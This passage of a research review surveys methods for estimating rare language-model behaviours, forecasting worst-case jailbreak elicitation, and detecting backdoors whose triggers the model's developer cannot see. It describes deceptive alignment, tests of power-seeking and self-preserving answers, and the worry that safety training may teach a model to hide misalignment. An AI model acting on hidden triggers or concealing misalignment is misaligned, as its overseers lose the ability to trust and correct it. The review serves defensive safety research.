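Here p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one. If the event occurs on a tenth of the new inputs, and each of those was 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. The other approach extrapolates from activations. The better version of it splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent.

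Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling must find inputs that cause the event, which might be impossible if the trigger is well hidden. Wu and Hilton compare this to a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, although the probability of that output is easy to estimate. They therefore remain interested in methods that use activations. They also acknowledge that the behaviors worth worrying about involve long outputs or actions, not single tokens.

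Wu and Hilton's comparison may also overstate how well importance sampling works. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose an estimator that calculates the probability in steps, using a series of increasingly strict thresholds. If there are six thresholds and a tenth of the activations that reach each one pass it, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

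In the one-layer and four-layer models, this estimator beat Wu and Hilton's activation method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic behavior might prefer that bias, since a false alarm does less harm than a miss.

### Forecasting the worst query

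In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size commercial models and realistic requests. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the behavior in question. Even a query the model nearly always refuses has some chance of getting a harmful answer, so these probabilities show how close the model came to failing even when a test produces no failures.

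The forecast concerns the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large n:

−log Q(n) = C / n^k

Jones and colleagues fitted the constants C and k to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then extended the curve to more queries. Suppose Q is 0.01% at one query in 100 and 0.1% at one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q by 0.75, so the forecast for Q is about 0.56% at one in 10,000 and 2.1% at one in 100,000.

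One set of tests measured whether a model would give out information about dangerous substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If the last two figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of 10 must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average (on a logarithmic scale). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

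They also tested whether unusual instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no instruction in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%.

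The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. A backdoor could make the forecast fail even if the distribution stays the same. If one query in 50,000 contains the trigger, a test of 900 queries has a 98% chance of containing none, in which case the ten highest values all come from ordinary queries. A deployment with 90,000 queries would contain about two with the trigger, and no one could predict the model's responses to those two from the ordinary queries.

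Low-probability estimation and extreme-value forecasts estimate what a trained model does, but they don't predict what a model will learn during training. A developer could apply them to checkpoints during a run and would still have to guess how later training will change the result.

### Catching the trigger when it appears

A developer who can't forecast a backdoor or find it in testing might still recognize the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to analyze when this is possible.

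The attacker starts with a function that gives a yes-or-no answer to every input. The attacker then receives a randomly drawn trigger and picks a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which function it received.

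If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest success rate that can be guaranteed is roughly:

1 − constant × V × ε

or 50%, if that is higher. V is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that also appears in Manoj and Blum's bound on poisoned examples. The defender can therefore win reliably only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one input in V.

To win, the defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's answers. Most of these samples contain no altered inputs, so most of the new models learn something close to the original function. If the majority disagree with the suspect function about the input being tested, that input is probably the trigger. Suppose V is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in 10 million. Each new model can then train on about 2 million answers with at most a 20% chance of seeing an altered one, and the proof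 shows that the defender succeeds at least about 99.8% of the time.

A defender with limited computing power can be much worse off. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a general computer circuit so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. An efficient defense does exist for some simpler functions, including small decision trees with uniformly random inputs.

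The guarantee is hard to apply to a poisoned language model. It requires the trigger to be random, but someone who poisons training data usually chooses it. An attacker who can choose the trigger can pick two functions that differ on one input, and the defender can't tell which is the original. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, according to ARC's summary of the paper, so a model with 7 billion parameters would be covered only if the backdoor changed far fewer than one input in 7 billion. The defense also involves training new models of the same kind.

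ARC's researchers were mainly interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once it finds clues that training is over. They doubt that their defense would work against it, because the model's own reasoning would determine the trigger and new models might develop the same problem. They suggest that defenders instead use what they know about how the model was trained, information that the defender in the game doesn't have.

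### Predict the problem or fix it later?

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into forecasting. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue for a predictive science of training and against what they call "fix it in post", correcting a finished model without asking why it went wrong. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but not the model. Users can get around safety training by asking how something was done in the past or by writing in a less common language. If developers could predict such failures, they could avoid paying for a bad training run, then learn to correct a run in progress, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

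Chen, Lee and colleagues add that repeated safety training can overfit a model to the tests that found the problem and might teach it to hide its misalignment.

The best argument for fixes is that they are available now. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that many people in AI safety think reducing harm can't wait for a theory, because companies will release models whether or not anyone understands training. Others doubt that a useful theory is possible for systems this complex and random, and the weak forecasts above give that doubt some support. A fix also doesn't require knowing which of several billion documents caused the problem.

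To fix a rare behavior, however, developers usually need a prompt that reveals it. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their German-switching backdoor because they knew what to correct, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training that did not target it. Nobody has yet shown that forecasting would have done better, since the forecasting tests used traits that are common in the data and visible without a trigger. Biderman and colleagues want their science to supplement practical safeguards, and on this evidence a developer who relied on forecasts alone would be taking a large risk.

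*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, asks for work on both forecasting and repair. AISI wants a theory that could predict when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, early enough for developers to intervene "before harm is done and before money is spent". It also asks which training conditions lead to which outcomes, how much of the variation comes from random initialization, and whether developers can monitor the relevant quantities with little overhead during large runs. Another question is whether a theory using only a few measurements could predict if training will recover from corrupted data. AISI lists this question as new and knows of no prior work on it. For repair, AISI asks for training methods that remove backdoors planted by data poisoning with a high success rate, and for mathematical limits on how quickly a model forgets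 its safety training when developers fine-tune it further.
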